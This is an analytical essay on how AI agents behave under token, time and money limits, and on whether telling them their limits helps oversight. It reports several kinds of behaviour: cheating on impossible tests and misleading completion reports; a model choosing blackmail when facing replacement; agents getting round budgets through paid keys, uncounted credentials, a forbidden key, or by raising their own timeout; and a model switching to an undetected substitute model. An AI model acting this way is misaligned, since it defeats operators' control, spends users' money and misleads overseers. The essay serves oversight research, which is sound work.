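Well into one coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* quotes the model's reasoning then: "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." In this example, the agent responded sensibly and kept working.

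The researchers studied cheating separately, using programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a fast function that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists. This function passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and faded once the tests passed.

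To test whether the "desperate" pattern contributed to the cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it while the model worked, a technique called steering. The model cheated more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. In some runs with a stronger "desperate" pattern, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical even as the model cheated, so a reader would have had no warning from the tone.

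In a later study, *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, by steering it on coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Strengthening a desperation pattern raised cheating from 41 to 83 percent on one task, and weakening it lowered cheating from 97 to 64 percent on another.

Anthropic's two findings don't show that a low budget causes cheating, because neither tests whether a low budget strengthens the pattern enough to change what the agent does. In the coding session, the pattern became active after the model noticed its token use, and the model kept working. In the cheating tests, the researchers changed the strength of the pattern, not the agent's budget, and the time limit applied to how fast the finished program ran.

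Anthropic's other example of the "desperate" pattern does involve a deadline. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. The pattern peaked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and chose blackmail. This version blackmailed someone in 22 percent of runs across similar scenarios, and steering toward "desperate" raised the rate. Because the scenario combined a deadline with a threat of replacement, the effect of the deadline alone is unclear.

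### Cheating after repeated failure

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also looked for an activation pattern that represents a task going badly. Qwen and two other open models wrote stories about 50 everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. The models were told not to use emotional words or say outright how the job was going. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers averaged the activations for the stories in which the job went badly, subtracted the average for those in which it went well, and removed features common in neutral text.

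They then showed the models a failed test, followed by a sentence stating how many times the repair had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The pattern grew stronger as the number of failures rose from 1 to about 10, then levelled off. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect. This weakly suggests that the pattern depends more on setbacks than on the time a task takes, although the seconds covered only one test and the agent had no time budget to compare them with.

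To steer the model, the researchers added

*α* × (length of the activation vector) × (direction of the pattern)

to its activations at one layer of the network. A negative *α* weakens the pattern. On the task where Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs without steering, the rate fell to 83 percent at *α* = −0.125, 39 percent at −0.25 and zero at −0.5. On the other task it rose from 41 to 87 percent at +0.25. With moderate steering in either direction, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. The steering changed how long it kept trying honest repairs before it edited the tests.

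The strongest negative steering stopped the cheating but also made the model misread its results. In 13 of 20 runs at *α* = −0.5, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after being shown that it had failed. The steering caused these false reports, rather than a shortage of budget.

Without steering, the pattern in Qwen strengthened over the ten turns before the model cheated, and cheating runs began to differ from honest ones about five turns beforehand. However, no particular level triggered cheating. In 73 percent of the runs without cheating, the pattern at some point reached the level typical of cheating runs. The natural rise was only about a tenth of the steering dose that raised cheating, so it probably explains only part of the cheating without steering. In GPT-OSS-20B, another of the models, the pattern didn't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

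If repeated failures lead agents to cheat, a tighter budget could make cheating more or less likely. It leaves less time for an honest solution, which could make a shortcut more attractive. But it also allows fewer attempts, so the run may end before the agent has failed often enough to start cheating. Only an experiment that varies the budget can show which effect is larger.

### Threats and criticism

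Some experiments put pressure on models in other ways. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could report the conflict, write code to satisfy the faulty test, or break the instructions by editing the test file. Some prompts described repeated failure and criticism, others threatened a shutdown, and the rest added no pressure.

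In the main experiment, two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. The researchers had planned to test repeated failure and the threat of shutdown together, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When they later separated the two, the three models that cheated did so in 68 percent of runs without pressure, 86 percent after repeated failure and 67 percent under the threat of shutdown. The result for repeated failure fits the work on internal patterns, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

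The agents' reports were often misleading. Agents cheated in 467 runs, counting those of two models added later. Two judge models agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97 percent of these runs but had explained it clearly to the user in only 30 percent. In 22 percent, the report stated or implied that the code followed the specification. In 35 percent, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

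Ozer and Nti then added an instruction to follow the specification when a test conflicts with it, leave that test failing, and explain why. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 runs, even though half of those runs still included the prompt about repeated failure. Much of the cheating therefore depended on the agents having no instruction about whether to follow the specification or the test, and perhaps on their having no acceptable way to stop.

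The same researchers also asked models what they would do in workplace dilemmas, some of which involved time pressure. One shortcut was to mark a failing test as skipped so that the results would look clean. Answering as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases across all types of pressure. These answers are weak evidence of what the models would do at work. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in its 200 dilemmas, including those that asked it to imagine human impulses, but it cheated in 103 of 120 programming runs.

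Raising the stakes doesn't reliably increase cheating either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle in versions that contained a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Some prompts only told the model to win, some promised rewards and punishments, and some said the model would be replaced if it lost. The differences between prompts affected cheating less than the researchers had expected.

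### Experiments that mention the budget

None of this pressure came from a shortage of tokens, calls or money. Very few experiments vary a stated budget and also record cheating, skipped checks or false reports of completion. The closest ones measure whether agents succeed, how much of the budget they use, or whether they ask for more.

In the program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, agents had little opportunity to cheat because they never saw the hidden tests, but the results are relevant to whether agents quit early. When the researchers stated a budget of 1,532 tokens without enforcing it, the agents used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, compared with 10,088 when they weren't told about a budget. Agents trying to stay within the stated budget would have stopped much sooner.

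In a smaller comparison under an enforced cap, Nabi and colleagues warned agents that going over budget would end the attempt immediately and that their work would be scored as it stood. These agents repaired 54.3 percent of the programs, compared with 57.9 percent for agents in the main experiment that were told only the budget. With just 138 runs in the warned group, this difference is too small to show that the warning did harm.

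Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance company Ramp, also found that a coding agent largely ignored its budget. To create a sense of urgency, the researchers showed the agent a running count of its spending and tied success more closely to that spending, but they saw no change. They also gave it a tool for requesting more budget, a rare direct test of whether agents ask, and the agent didn't use it once in more than 5,000 turns. This is less surprising if few of those turns came when money was short. Ramp Labs suggests that models aren't rewarded in training for being frugal, so they don't learn to connect a decision with its price. This agrees with Lamb and colleagues' finding that models trained only for success used about the same amount whatever their budget.

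Sonnet 4.5 hurried as if it were short of context when it wasn't, while Ramp's agent ignored the spending count it was shown. The models were different, and the limits also have different consequences. A model that fills its context window has to lose or condense some of what it has read before it can continue, but a dollar limit doesn't affect its work until someone enforces it. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned during training to prepare for the end of its window without learning anything comparable about money.

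There is even less evidence on whether agents take more risks late in a run. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, reported in August 2026 that agents with little budget left had been persuaded by others to risk failing their own tasks. An agent that expects to run out of budget anyway has less to lose, as in the 8-call gamble, but a single investigation can't show whether the same agents would have refused with more budget remaining.

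## Working around a metered tool or an exhausted account

An agent that has used up its allowance for a metered tool can sometimes continue in a way that the limit doesn't cover. For example, an agent with no web searches left but unlimited page fetches could fetch a search engine's results page and read the same links.

To call this a strategic workaround, an observer needs evidence of three things:

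- Awareness: the agent had run into the limit, or someone had told it about the limit.
- Uncounted route: the agent chose a way to continue that the limit didn't count.
- Purpose: the agent had reason to know that the operator meant the limit to stop it.

The search agent knew its limit and took an uncounted route, but this may not be a workaround, depending on why the operator set the limit. If the operator capped searches only because the search company charges for each one, fetching the page saves money, as the operator wanted. If the operator wanted the agent to stop gathering material and start writing, fetching the page is a workaround. The agent can't tell which reason applies from the number of searches alone.

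An agent can also break a limit without a workaround if nothing enforces it. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt allowed Claude Code up to 20 attempts to beat a published method, but nothing enforced the cap. Claude Code planned its twentieth attempt under the title "Final Comprehensive Approach", but it still hadn't beaten the method and continued to a 38th attempt. The paper attributes this to the agent ranking the performance goal above the cap.

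Switching to another account or model is not suspicious in itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design choices for the software around a model, lists both as ordinary options when an account runs out, alongside waiting and stopping. Its main condition is that the software always shows the user which model answered.

### A subscription limit and a paid key

The most detailed public case comes from a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, which includes billing figures and excerpts from the session's transcript. In mid-July 2026, the user split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had written instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions prohibited the ChatGPT website but didn't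 mention OpenAI's API, which the user hadn't planned to use and so hadn't thought to forbid. The API charges by the token and is billed separately from the subscription.

By the user's account, one session then ran out of its subscription allowance. An on-screen message offered the choice of buying more credits or trying again on 25 July. Instead, the session wrote scripts that called the API directly, using a key from the settings file of the user's own application. The same file held a Google key, and the scripts could send work to OpenAI or Google, both of which billed the user.

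OpenAI's billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, all through one key. The cost was about $453, or 24 cents per request. OpenAI automatically charged the user's card three times, for $329.25 in total. The user can't say how much the agent spent with Google, because the application was also using the Google key.

The user had set a spending limit of $600 for the month, with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, but July ended at $812.47. The user concluded that the limit had worked as a notification. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a vendor's guide, offers a likely reason. It cites OpenAI's documentation, which says that spending alerts don't stop requests and that only a separate hard-limit setting does. The post doesn't say whether the user had turned that setting on. About $360 of the total came from the rest of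 the month's use, so the agent's one day of spending was below $600 on its own.

The agent certainly avoided the subscription limit, since API calls don't count against it, but whether it knew about the limit is less certain than the post's summary suggests. The user cites line numbers from a saved transcript of about 4,440 lines. The first draft of a script is at lines 1 to 17, the agent reports waiting for API responses around line 1,100, and the limit message comes at the end. If the transcript is in chronological order, the agent was using the paid API before this message appeared. When another forum member asked about the sequence, the user repeated that the agent wrote the scripts after the session reached its limit. An earlier limit message could explain the discrepancy, but the published excerpts don't include one. The billing records confirm the spending but don't show why it began.

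The evidence about purpose is also weak. According to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* as of May 2026, users who reach their limit may buy credits or run extra tasks with an API key at standard rates. The subscription limit was therefore there to make the user decide whether to pay more, not to end the work. The agent had some reason to know that this decision was the user's, because the limit message presented continuing as a purchase. But nobody had told it to ask before spending, and its brief was to keep going.

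Several people who replied thought the agent had done what it was asked. One wrote that it had pursued the task with the capabilities and credentials available to it, and that the gap was in governance, because access to a billable key had amounted to permission to spend. Another called the episode a user error. The user accepted responsibility for the setup and said the agent had pursued the goal competently, but argued that an agent should stop and ask before it starts spending money. The user contrasted this with a coding agent that can't reach a website by one method and tries another, which is what its users want, but those alternatives are free. OpenAI's staff closed the thread while still reviewing the case, without giving a finding.

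The user had expected Codex to ask because Claude Code had always asked in their experience. That experience was risky to generalise from, and the next two cases both involve Claude models.

### An empty account and a separate one

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In his account of the report, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Opus had a password for an account with access to GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left. Opus reasoned that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer tested only the outputs. It then searched online for a free model and used that.

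Opus found the account empty and used a free workaround. The account may have been empty because nobody had topped it up, rather than because anyone meant to stop Opus. But Opus knowingly ignored the instruction about which model to use because the scorer wouldn't detect the switch, so the case is better evidence of specification gaming than of evading a budget. Opus's behavior would look more innocent if it had reported the switch, but Wiblin doesn't mention whether it did.

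A case in *RSIGym* (2026) comes closer to all three conditions. RSIGym is an environment in which AI agents research how to improve AI models, with a budget for services such as training and evaluation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 was both the research agent and the only model the agent could use as a teacher, meaning a model whose outputs help to train another. The budget didn't cover the computation that ran the agent, which the researchers paid for separately.

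Shortly after one run began, Opus 5 found the credentials for that separate account. It used them to send requests to about 14 models and checked its remaining budget before and after each request. The budget didn't change. Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about 6 cents, when the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

Opus 5 knew about the budget, since it kept checking the balance, and its measurements confirmed that the route it used wasn't counted. If its instructions stated the rule about teachers, it probably also had reason to know the route was off limits. *RSIGym* calls the episode a budget hack, but the agent wasn't short of money so early in the run. It had sent 15 requests across about 14 models, little more than one try each, and hadn't submitted any work. An agent might also compare balances only to learn what a request costs. The researchers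 were right to stop the run, but as a result nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have used the route for its actual research.

*Agent in a Bottle* defined the budget differently, counting the calls that powered the agent along with any others it made. An agent would therefore have gained nothing by moving its requests to the account that ran it.

### A key the prompt had ruled out

Neither of those accounts quotes an instruction to stop when the money ran out. Improvado, a company that sells marketing-data software, describes a case in which one line of the prompt told agents not to use a particular API key. The company was testing the agents on simulated customer-service tasks and meant to run them within a subscription it already paid for, so that extra runs would cost nothing. Overnight, an agent that couldn't finish its run by the intended method rewrote the simulation software to call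 the same models with the prohibited key. That night cost $1,768, and charges to the key over five test runs totaled $4,167.

If the account is accurate, this case gives the strongest evidence that an agent acted deliberately, because the agent had read an instruction against the route it took. The evidence that it knew of a limit is weaker, because Improvado says only that the agent hit "a blocker", which could have been a usage limit or an ordinary software error. If it was an error, the agent broke a rule about a key but wasn't responding to a limit. Improvado also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells software with permissions and limits for agents, and the article includes no transcript.

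The user in the Codex case has since added a line forbidding paid calls to every brief, and believes it would have prevented the July charges. Improvado already had such a line and concludes that it doesn't prevent paid calls. Neither ran a comparison, so the two incidents can't show how often an explicit prohibition works.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known early case dates from 2024 and involves the AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. In this system, language models propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. When one experiment exceeded its time limit, the system changed the code to allow more time instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, reports that it raised the limit from two hours to four.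 Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the collection, also worked on the AI Scientist.

The system knew about the limit because it had received a message that its run had timed out after 7,200 seconds. It changed the limit itself instead of working around it. Readers who checked the code that Sakana released found nothing in the prompts that prohibited this, and the edit appears to have been in the experiment script, which the system had been asked to change. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the incident may have involved an earlier version of the code, but the system probably treated the timeout as one more setting in the experiment.

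The table applies the three conditions to all six cases.

| Case | Aware of the limit? | Uncounted route? | Reason to know the limit was meant to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 20 attempts | Yes | No, it exceeded the limit | Yes |
| Codex, subscription | Order of events unclear | Yes | Weak |
| Opus 4.6, empty account | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Opus 5, research budget | Yes | Yes, and it checked | Probably |
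| Improvado, forbidden key | Not stated | Yes | Yes, for the key |
| AI Scientist, time limit | Yes | No, it raised the limit | No sign of it |

These are all single incidents. A controlled test would give many agents the same task, vary whether the limit is low enough to constrain them and whether they know its purpose, and count how often they use a method that doesn't count toward it. No published experiment seems to have done this.

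### How a limit could create a motive

METR's assessment also bears on why an agent would seek extra resources. Wiblin argues that training gives agents a motive to acquire more computing power, even if their only goal is to finish the task. Companies train models to complete tasks, or at least to convince a grader that they have. In both tests and real use, agents usually have limited computing power and must finish before it runs out, so having more makes success more likely.

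Wiblin considers this the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very robust.

The argument depends on the limit being tight, because extra resources don't help an agent that already has more than it can use. The motive to get more should be strongest on tasks that the agent can't finish with what it has.

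METR found that cheating was common on hard tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Wiblin says companies report much lower rates because cheating becomes this frequent only when a task is very difficult or impossible. These figures cover every kind of cheating, such as tampering with the timer in a speed test, so they don't show how often agents tried to get more computing power.

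It is also unclear what training rewards. If the agent can't get around the limits in training, its attempts to get extra resources always fail and go unrewarded, so it would have to carry the habit over from other shortcuts that did work. Penalties for exceeding the budget, like those of Lamb and colleagues, wouldn't necessarily help. Because they apply only to counted steps, they could strengthen the agent's incentive to look for uncounted ones.

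METR's evidence on motive includes a collection of incidents, which METR keeps up to date in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. Of the 44, 18 came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies that took part in the assessment reported the other two anonymously.

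The collection can't show how often agents behave this way. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and chose the 18 as the most interesting. A language model searched public documents for the 24, and METR kept those that were described in enough detail. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, a split that probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but it has no count of the runs without incidents and can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

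Companies could also withdraw from the assessment without any announcement, and could redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it relies on good relations with the companies.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to. But METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The cases above fit this pattern. The Codex session spent $453 on the batch it had been given, and Opus 4.6 used a free model to answer the question it had been given. The argument about motive explains this behaviour well, but it gives much less reason to expect an agent to hoard resources it has no task for.

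### Overruns that no agent chose

An agent can run up an unexpected bill without working around a limit. In *Unexpected API charges from Codex CLI despite ChatGPT login*, another user of OpenAI's forum had signed in to Codex with a subscription, but the program picked up an API key from the settings file of whichever project the user had open and charged the work to it. The charges had reached about $10 when the user's usage limit stopped them, and the problem went away after the user installed a newer version. This resembles the July case on a smaller scale, except that the agent seems to have made no decision about payment.

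The agent also makes no choice when software mistakes an exhausted quota for a rate limit. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, one cause is that some software recognises a rate limit by the wording of the message, and a quota message such as "Weekly limit, try again in two days" matches the same pattern.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building or running agents. It lists 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, plus 47 other entries that are mostly requests for budget features or acknowledgements by developers that such features were missing or broken. The largest loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in how the software condensed long conversations.

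Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight categories.

| Category | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplied costs | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

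The boundaries between categories are loose. A second reader who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the original labels (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The two readers agreed much more, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or a developer's comment.

Khan makes no claim about how common overruns are. The catalogue is weighted towards projects with known cost problems, because Khan chose projects that offered a budget setting or had a complaint about runaway spending, then searched them for terms such as "infinite loop". In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without those criteria, 12 had at least one relevant report, but this does not show what share of agent runs had overruns.

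None of the eight categories is for agents that deliberately took another route. Khan classified the entries by technical cause, not by what the agent knew, so they could include a few workarounds. But an agent doesn't need a motive to get into a retry loop, where it repeats a failing step through the metered route and every attempt appears on the bill.

A limit can also fail because it counts the wrong thing. Khan gave several agent frameworks a dollar cap and the same repetitive task. Some could limit only the number of steps or turns, and with one of Anthropic's models their spending reached almost 14 times the cap. Tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked spending only after each call, so they still allowed one call too many.

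Khan's test of delegated budgets shows that agents can overspend a shared budget even when each checks it first. Three helper agents shared 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each agent had to make one call that cost 23 units. In the faulty version, a helper checked that enough money remained, made its call, and recorded the cost when the answer came back. In all 30 trials, all three helpers checked before any had recorded a cost, so each saw the full 60 units and together they spent 69.

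In the corrected version, a helper had to reserve an estimated 31 units before calling, and a lock stopped the others from checking the budget at the same time. The first reservation left only 29 units, so the software refused the other two helpers. The helpers never exceeded the budget in 30 trials, but only one of the three calls went ahead, even though two would have used only 46 units. When Khan raised the budget to 100 and gave each helper a separate third, all three calls went through and used 69 units in total.

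Khan ran the model at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 trials amount to repeats of one demonstration. That matters little here because the result follows from the arithmetic. Every helper in the faulty version had checked the budget and found enough left, and the overspending came entirely from the bookkeeping.

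## Whether telling agents their limits helps or hurts oversight

An operator who sets a limit makes three separate choices: what to tell the agent, whether the limit is hard or advisory, and what the agent may do on reaching it. Discussions of budgets often treat these as one choice. Docker's ceiling and Anthropic's session cap, for example, are both hard limits, but only Docker's ends the run permanently. Anthropic's task budget is disclosed to the agent but not enforced.

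Nabi and colleagues varied the first two choices independently. Under an enforced cap, their agents repaired fewer programs but used 1,179 tokens per successful repair, down from 13,720. On a smaller set of programs, success rose from 63 percent with a budget for one attempt to 71 percent with two and 82 percent with four. The researchers conclude that operators should focus on where to set a cap and whether to enforce it, because the wording around it made no useful difference.

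That conclusion is about how many programs get repaired. The agents couldn't ask for more, and no one supervised them, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure helps an overseer. Nabi and colleagues leave that question to long-term studies inside companies.

### Four arrangements compared

The operator's own meter can record the agent's spending in every arrangement below. The arrangements differ in what else the operator can learn from the agent's behaviour and messages.

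| Arrangement | What the overseer sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hidden | Spending, and the point where the run stopped | The run ends mid-step with no explanation; the agent may act on a wrong guess |
| Total stated once | Spending, and any plan the agent wrote for that total | The agent loses count; the figure is out of date if the operator changes the limit |
| Running count | Spending, and how the work changes as the count falls | The agent hurries near the end, or times its actions by the count |
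| Running count and a way to ask for more | All of the above, plus the agent's stated needs and reasons | Late, padded or needless requests; approval by habit |

A running count helps an overseer less if the overseer can't see it, and Anthropic's countdown goes only to the model. An operator's software can also send the model a figure for the tokens remaining, which is useful when the software has replaced a long conversation with a summary and the server no longer has a count of the tokens used earlier. But Anthropic warns that if the software keeps lowering this figure while also resending the whole conversation, the model gets a figure that is too low and wraps up early. An operator who made this mistake would find no error message to explain the unfinished work.

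### The case for telling the agent

Supporters of disclosure can argue that an agent that knows it is near its limit will save its work, report what is unfinished, and request a larger budget before it has to stop. They can also argue that these requests give the overseer information that a usage meter can't provide. Each claim depends on different evidence.

The claim about saving work has the most support. The running count helped most on software repairs with a tight limit, where finishing before the cut-off matters. An abrupt stop can also leave an action half done, and agents handle that kind of uncertainty badly. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models a set of invented household, business and technical tasks. In 12 of the tasks the agent had to change something, for example by issuing a refund, and the system sometimes replied ambiguously to that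 change. Agents completed 70 of 180 attempts when the reply was clear, 67 of 180 when it was ambiguous but the change had taken effect, and 14 of 180 when it was ambiguous and the change had not taken effect. In 235 of the 310 attempts where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried.

Those ambiguous replies came from the tools, not from an exhausted budget. But whoever resumes a run that stopped mid-refund faces the same question. An agent that knew it had one call left could have avoided starting the refund.

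An agent needs notice before it reaches a limit so that it can write down why it was halfway through changing a file and what it meant to do next. An opponent of disclosure could object that software can do the saving, as it does under Anthropic's session cap, but a saved file doesn't record this information. The final turn that Bernstein's program gives an agent when a fifth of the budget remains would be enough notice, without a countdown from the first call, so this part of the argument supports late notice as much as full disclosure.

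The claim about reporting assumes that the agent's account is accurate. The agents that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment usually failed to explain the conflict clearly. Anthropic also reports, from building software for long-running agents, that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A final report is therefore most useful when the overseer can check it quickly, so "tests 4 and 7 still fail" is more useful than "nearly complete".

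Oversight is least reliable when it depends on agents asking for help in time, because an agent may not use a budget count or a request tool even when it has both. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested usually recognised failing runs late, and Ramp Labs' agent never used its tool for requesting more budget.

When an agent asks for a larger budget, its request can give the approver information that the number of actions used doesn't. If the agent lists its remaining steps, the approver can more easily tell whether it is nearly finished or going in circles, but this works only if the approver sometimes refuses.

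### The case against

An agent that knows its limit can plan around it, by batching its actions or by looking early for ways to act that don't count toward it. Hiding the number from the agent seems to remove its reason to look for them.

But agents can infer hidden limits from errors and sudden stops, such as the AI Scientist's timeout. They can also learn from being allowed to continue. In the earlier example with three equally likely budgets of 8, 12 and 15 calls, an agent that completes a ninth call can rule out 8, and one that completes a thirteenth can conclude that it has 15. Training could also teach a model roughly where its runs tend to end, even if nobody states the limit.

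An agent can't always learn from hitting a hidden limit. If a cap ends the run and the agent keeps no notes, it can't use that information later. If the surrounding software handles rate-limit errors, the agent may not learn that a rate limit exists. Hiding limits can therefore delay a workaround, and sometimes prevent one. But it doesn't stop the agent from taking a route that the limit doesn't count, which the agent may do simply because it is convenient. Closing that route gives more protection than hiding the limit, and the operator keeps the benefits of telling the agent its limits.

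Most of the evidence that a known limit makes agents hurry comes from Sonnet 4.5, which hurried because it misjudged how much room it had. A model given no figure can make the same mistake. There is better evidence for the danger of a limit that is accurately stated but far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Anthropic advises running typical tasks without a budget first, then starting with a figure that covers 99 percent of them. Few tasks would reach a budget that large, so it would protect against the rare runaway run without affecting ordinary work, though it would also save little money on most runs.

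A subtler objection is that disclosure tells the agent when oversight by budget will end. Suppose the operator reviews the work each time an allowance runs out, and refuses to renew it if the agent has broken a rule. Let *g* be what the agent gains from breaking the rule, *v* the value to it of another allowance, and *p* the chance that there would otherwise be one. The agent does better to keep the rule when

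*p* × *v* > *g*.

If *v* is 4 and *g* is 1, any chance above one in four is enough. If an agent knows this is its last allowance, *p* is 0 and the threat of refusal no longer affects it, so keeping the end uncertain preserves the threat.

The calculation applies only to an agent that values future budgets. An agent that does one task and remembers nothing afterwards has *v* = 0, so the threat never restrained it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents behave worse when they know a budget is their last. If an agent might, the operator can tell it that it has 100 calls without saying which ones a person will read, and a person can review the whole run after it ends. Irreversible actions should need approval however much budget remains.

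### Cognition's million-token window

To stop Sonnet 4.5 from hurrying, Cognition enabled a test version of the model with a one-million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, this convinced the model that it had plenty of room, and it stopped taking shortcuts. In the personal essay *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael calls this lying to the model.

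The remedy depended on the model expecting space that Cognition didn't intend to let it use. That misled the model, whether or not a model can be wronged, even though the window was real and Nolan's account mentions no false statement in the prompt. Similarly, a client misleads a contractor by letting them plan for five months while knowing the job will end after one, even if neither of them mentions a date.

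Cognition's defence would be that the model already had a false belief about its remaining tokens, and that underestimating them did more harm than overestimating them. Suppose the model always assumes it has half the tokens that really remain. With a 200,000-token window and 100,000 used, it believes it has 50,000 left and hurries. With a 1-million-token window and the same number used, it believes it has 450,000 left, although Cognition will allow only another 100,000. This error is larger, but it does less damage as long as the software handles what happens when the model reaches Cognition's limit.

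The software has to handle the cap. After 190,000 tokens, a model working as if it had hundreds of thousands left may begin a large rewrite when only 10,000 remain. It has no reason to write a summary or leave the files in order. Cognition's engineers wrote that they now had to work out when the model would summarise by itself and when they had to step in. An agent that doesn't know its real limit also can't give its overseer the early notice that justified disclosing the limit.

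Other remedies don't depend on giving the model a false belief. Anthropic used resets, which pass a written handoff to a fresh context. It found that condensing the conversation wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, which could still hurry, but that full resets made the software more complex and added tokens and delay. Igbinedion and colleagues used training to roughly halve the remarks about length. Cognition could also have told the model in the prompt that the software would save its work at 200,000 tokens and continue in a new context, so it didn't need to finish early. Whether that would have worked as well is unknown.

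Workarounds of this kind also become outdated, as Anthropic found with its resets. If a model already judged its remaining space correctly, an inflated window would introduce an error.

#### If stated limits lose their credibility

An agent in a single run may never discover that its context window was larger than the number of tokens it was allowed to use. Models could still learn this over time from training on such runs, from notes that persist between sessions, or from public accounts of the trick. A model that had learned to divide stated windows by five would treat a fully usable window of 200,000 tokens as 40,000 and start hurrying again.

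Limits that are looser than stated cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example, an agent that believes it has 8 calls has no reason to take the safe path, which needs 10. Suppose the agent instead thinks the real limit is at least 10 with probability *s*. The safe path then succeeds with probability *s*, and the shortcut still succeeds half the time, so an agent that cares only about success should start the safe path once *s* exceeds ½. If the limit really is 8, it will run out of calls two short of finishing the task.

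Nobody seems to have tested whether false budgets reduce a model's trust in later ones, but models may notice when a budget is false. Nolan reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were odd, and in one test it asked the evaluators to be honest about what was happening. Noticing a strange scenario is different from noticing a false token count, but operators who want agents to stop at stated limits have good reason to keep those limits true.

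### Making disclosure safer

Much of the danger in telling an agent its limit arises when the limit measures the wrong thing. If the operator cares about edits, the limit should count files changed as well as tool calls, so that a script that edits a hundred files uses a hundred units. The same applies to messages sent, records deleted and purchases made. An agent that knows such a limit can still save tool calls by batching its actions, but it can't take more actions than the limit allows.

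Limits should also apply to the credentials that make spending possible. The Codex session could make paid calls only because it could read a paid key. Anthropic keeps such credentials outside the environment where its hosted agents' code runs. When an agent calls an outside service, a separate program fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic adopted this design to stop attackers from tricking an agent into revealing its credentials, but it would also stop an agent from using a stray key to get around a limit. The company considered giving agents credentials with narrow permissions instead, but objected that this relies on assumptions about what a capable model can't do with them.

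An agent also needs something left to report with. Before each call, the software can check that

spent + most the next call could cost + reserve ≤ *B*.

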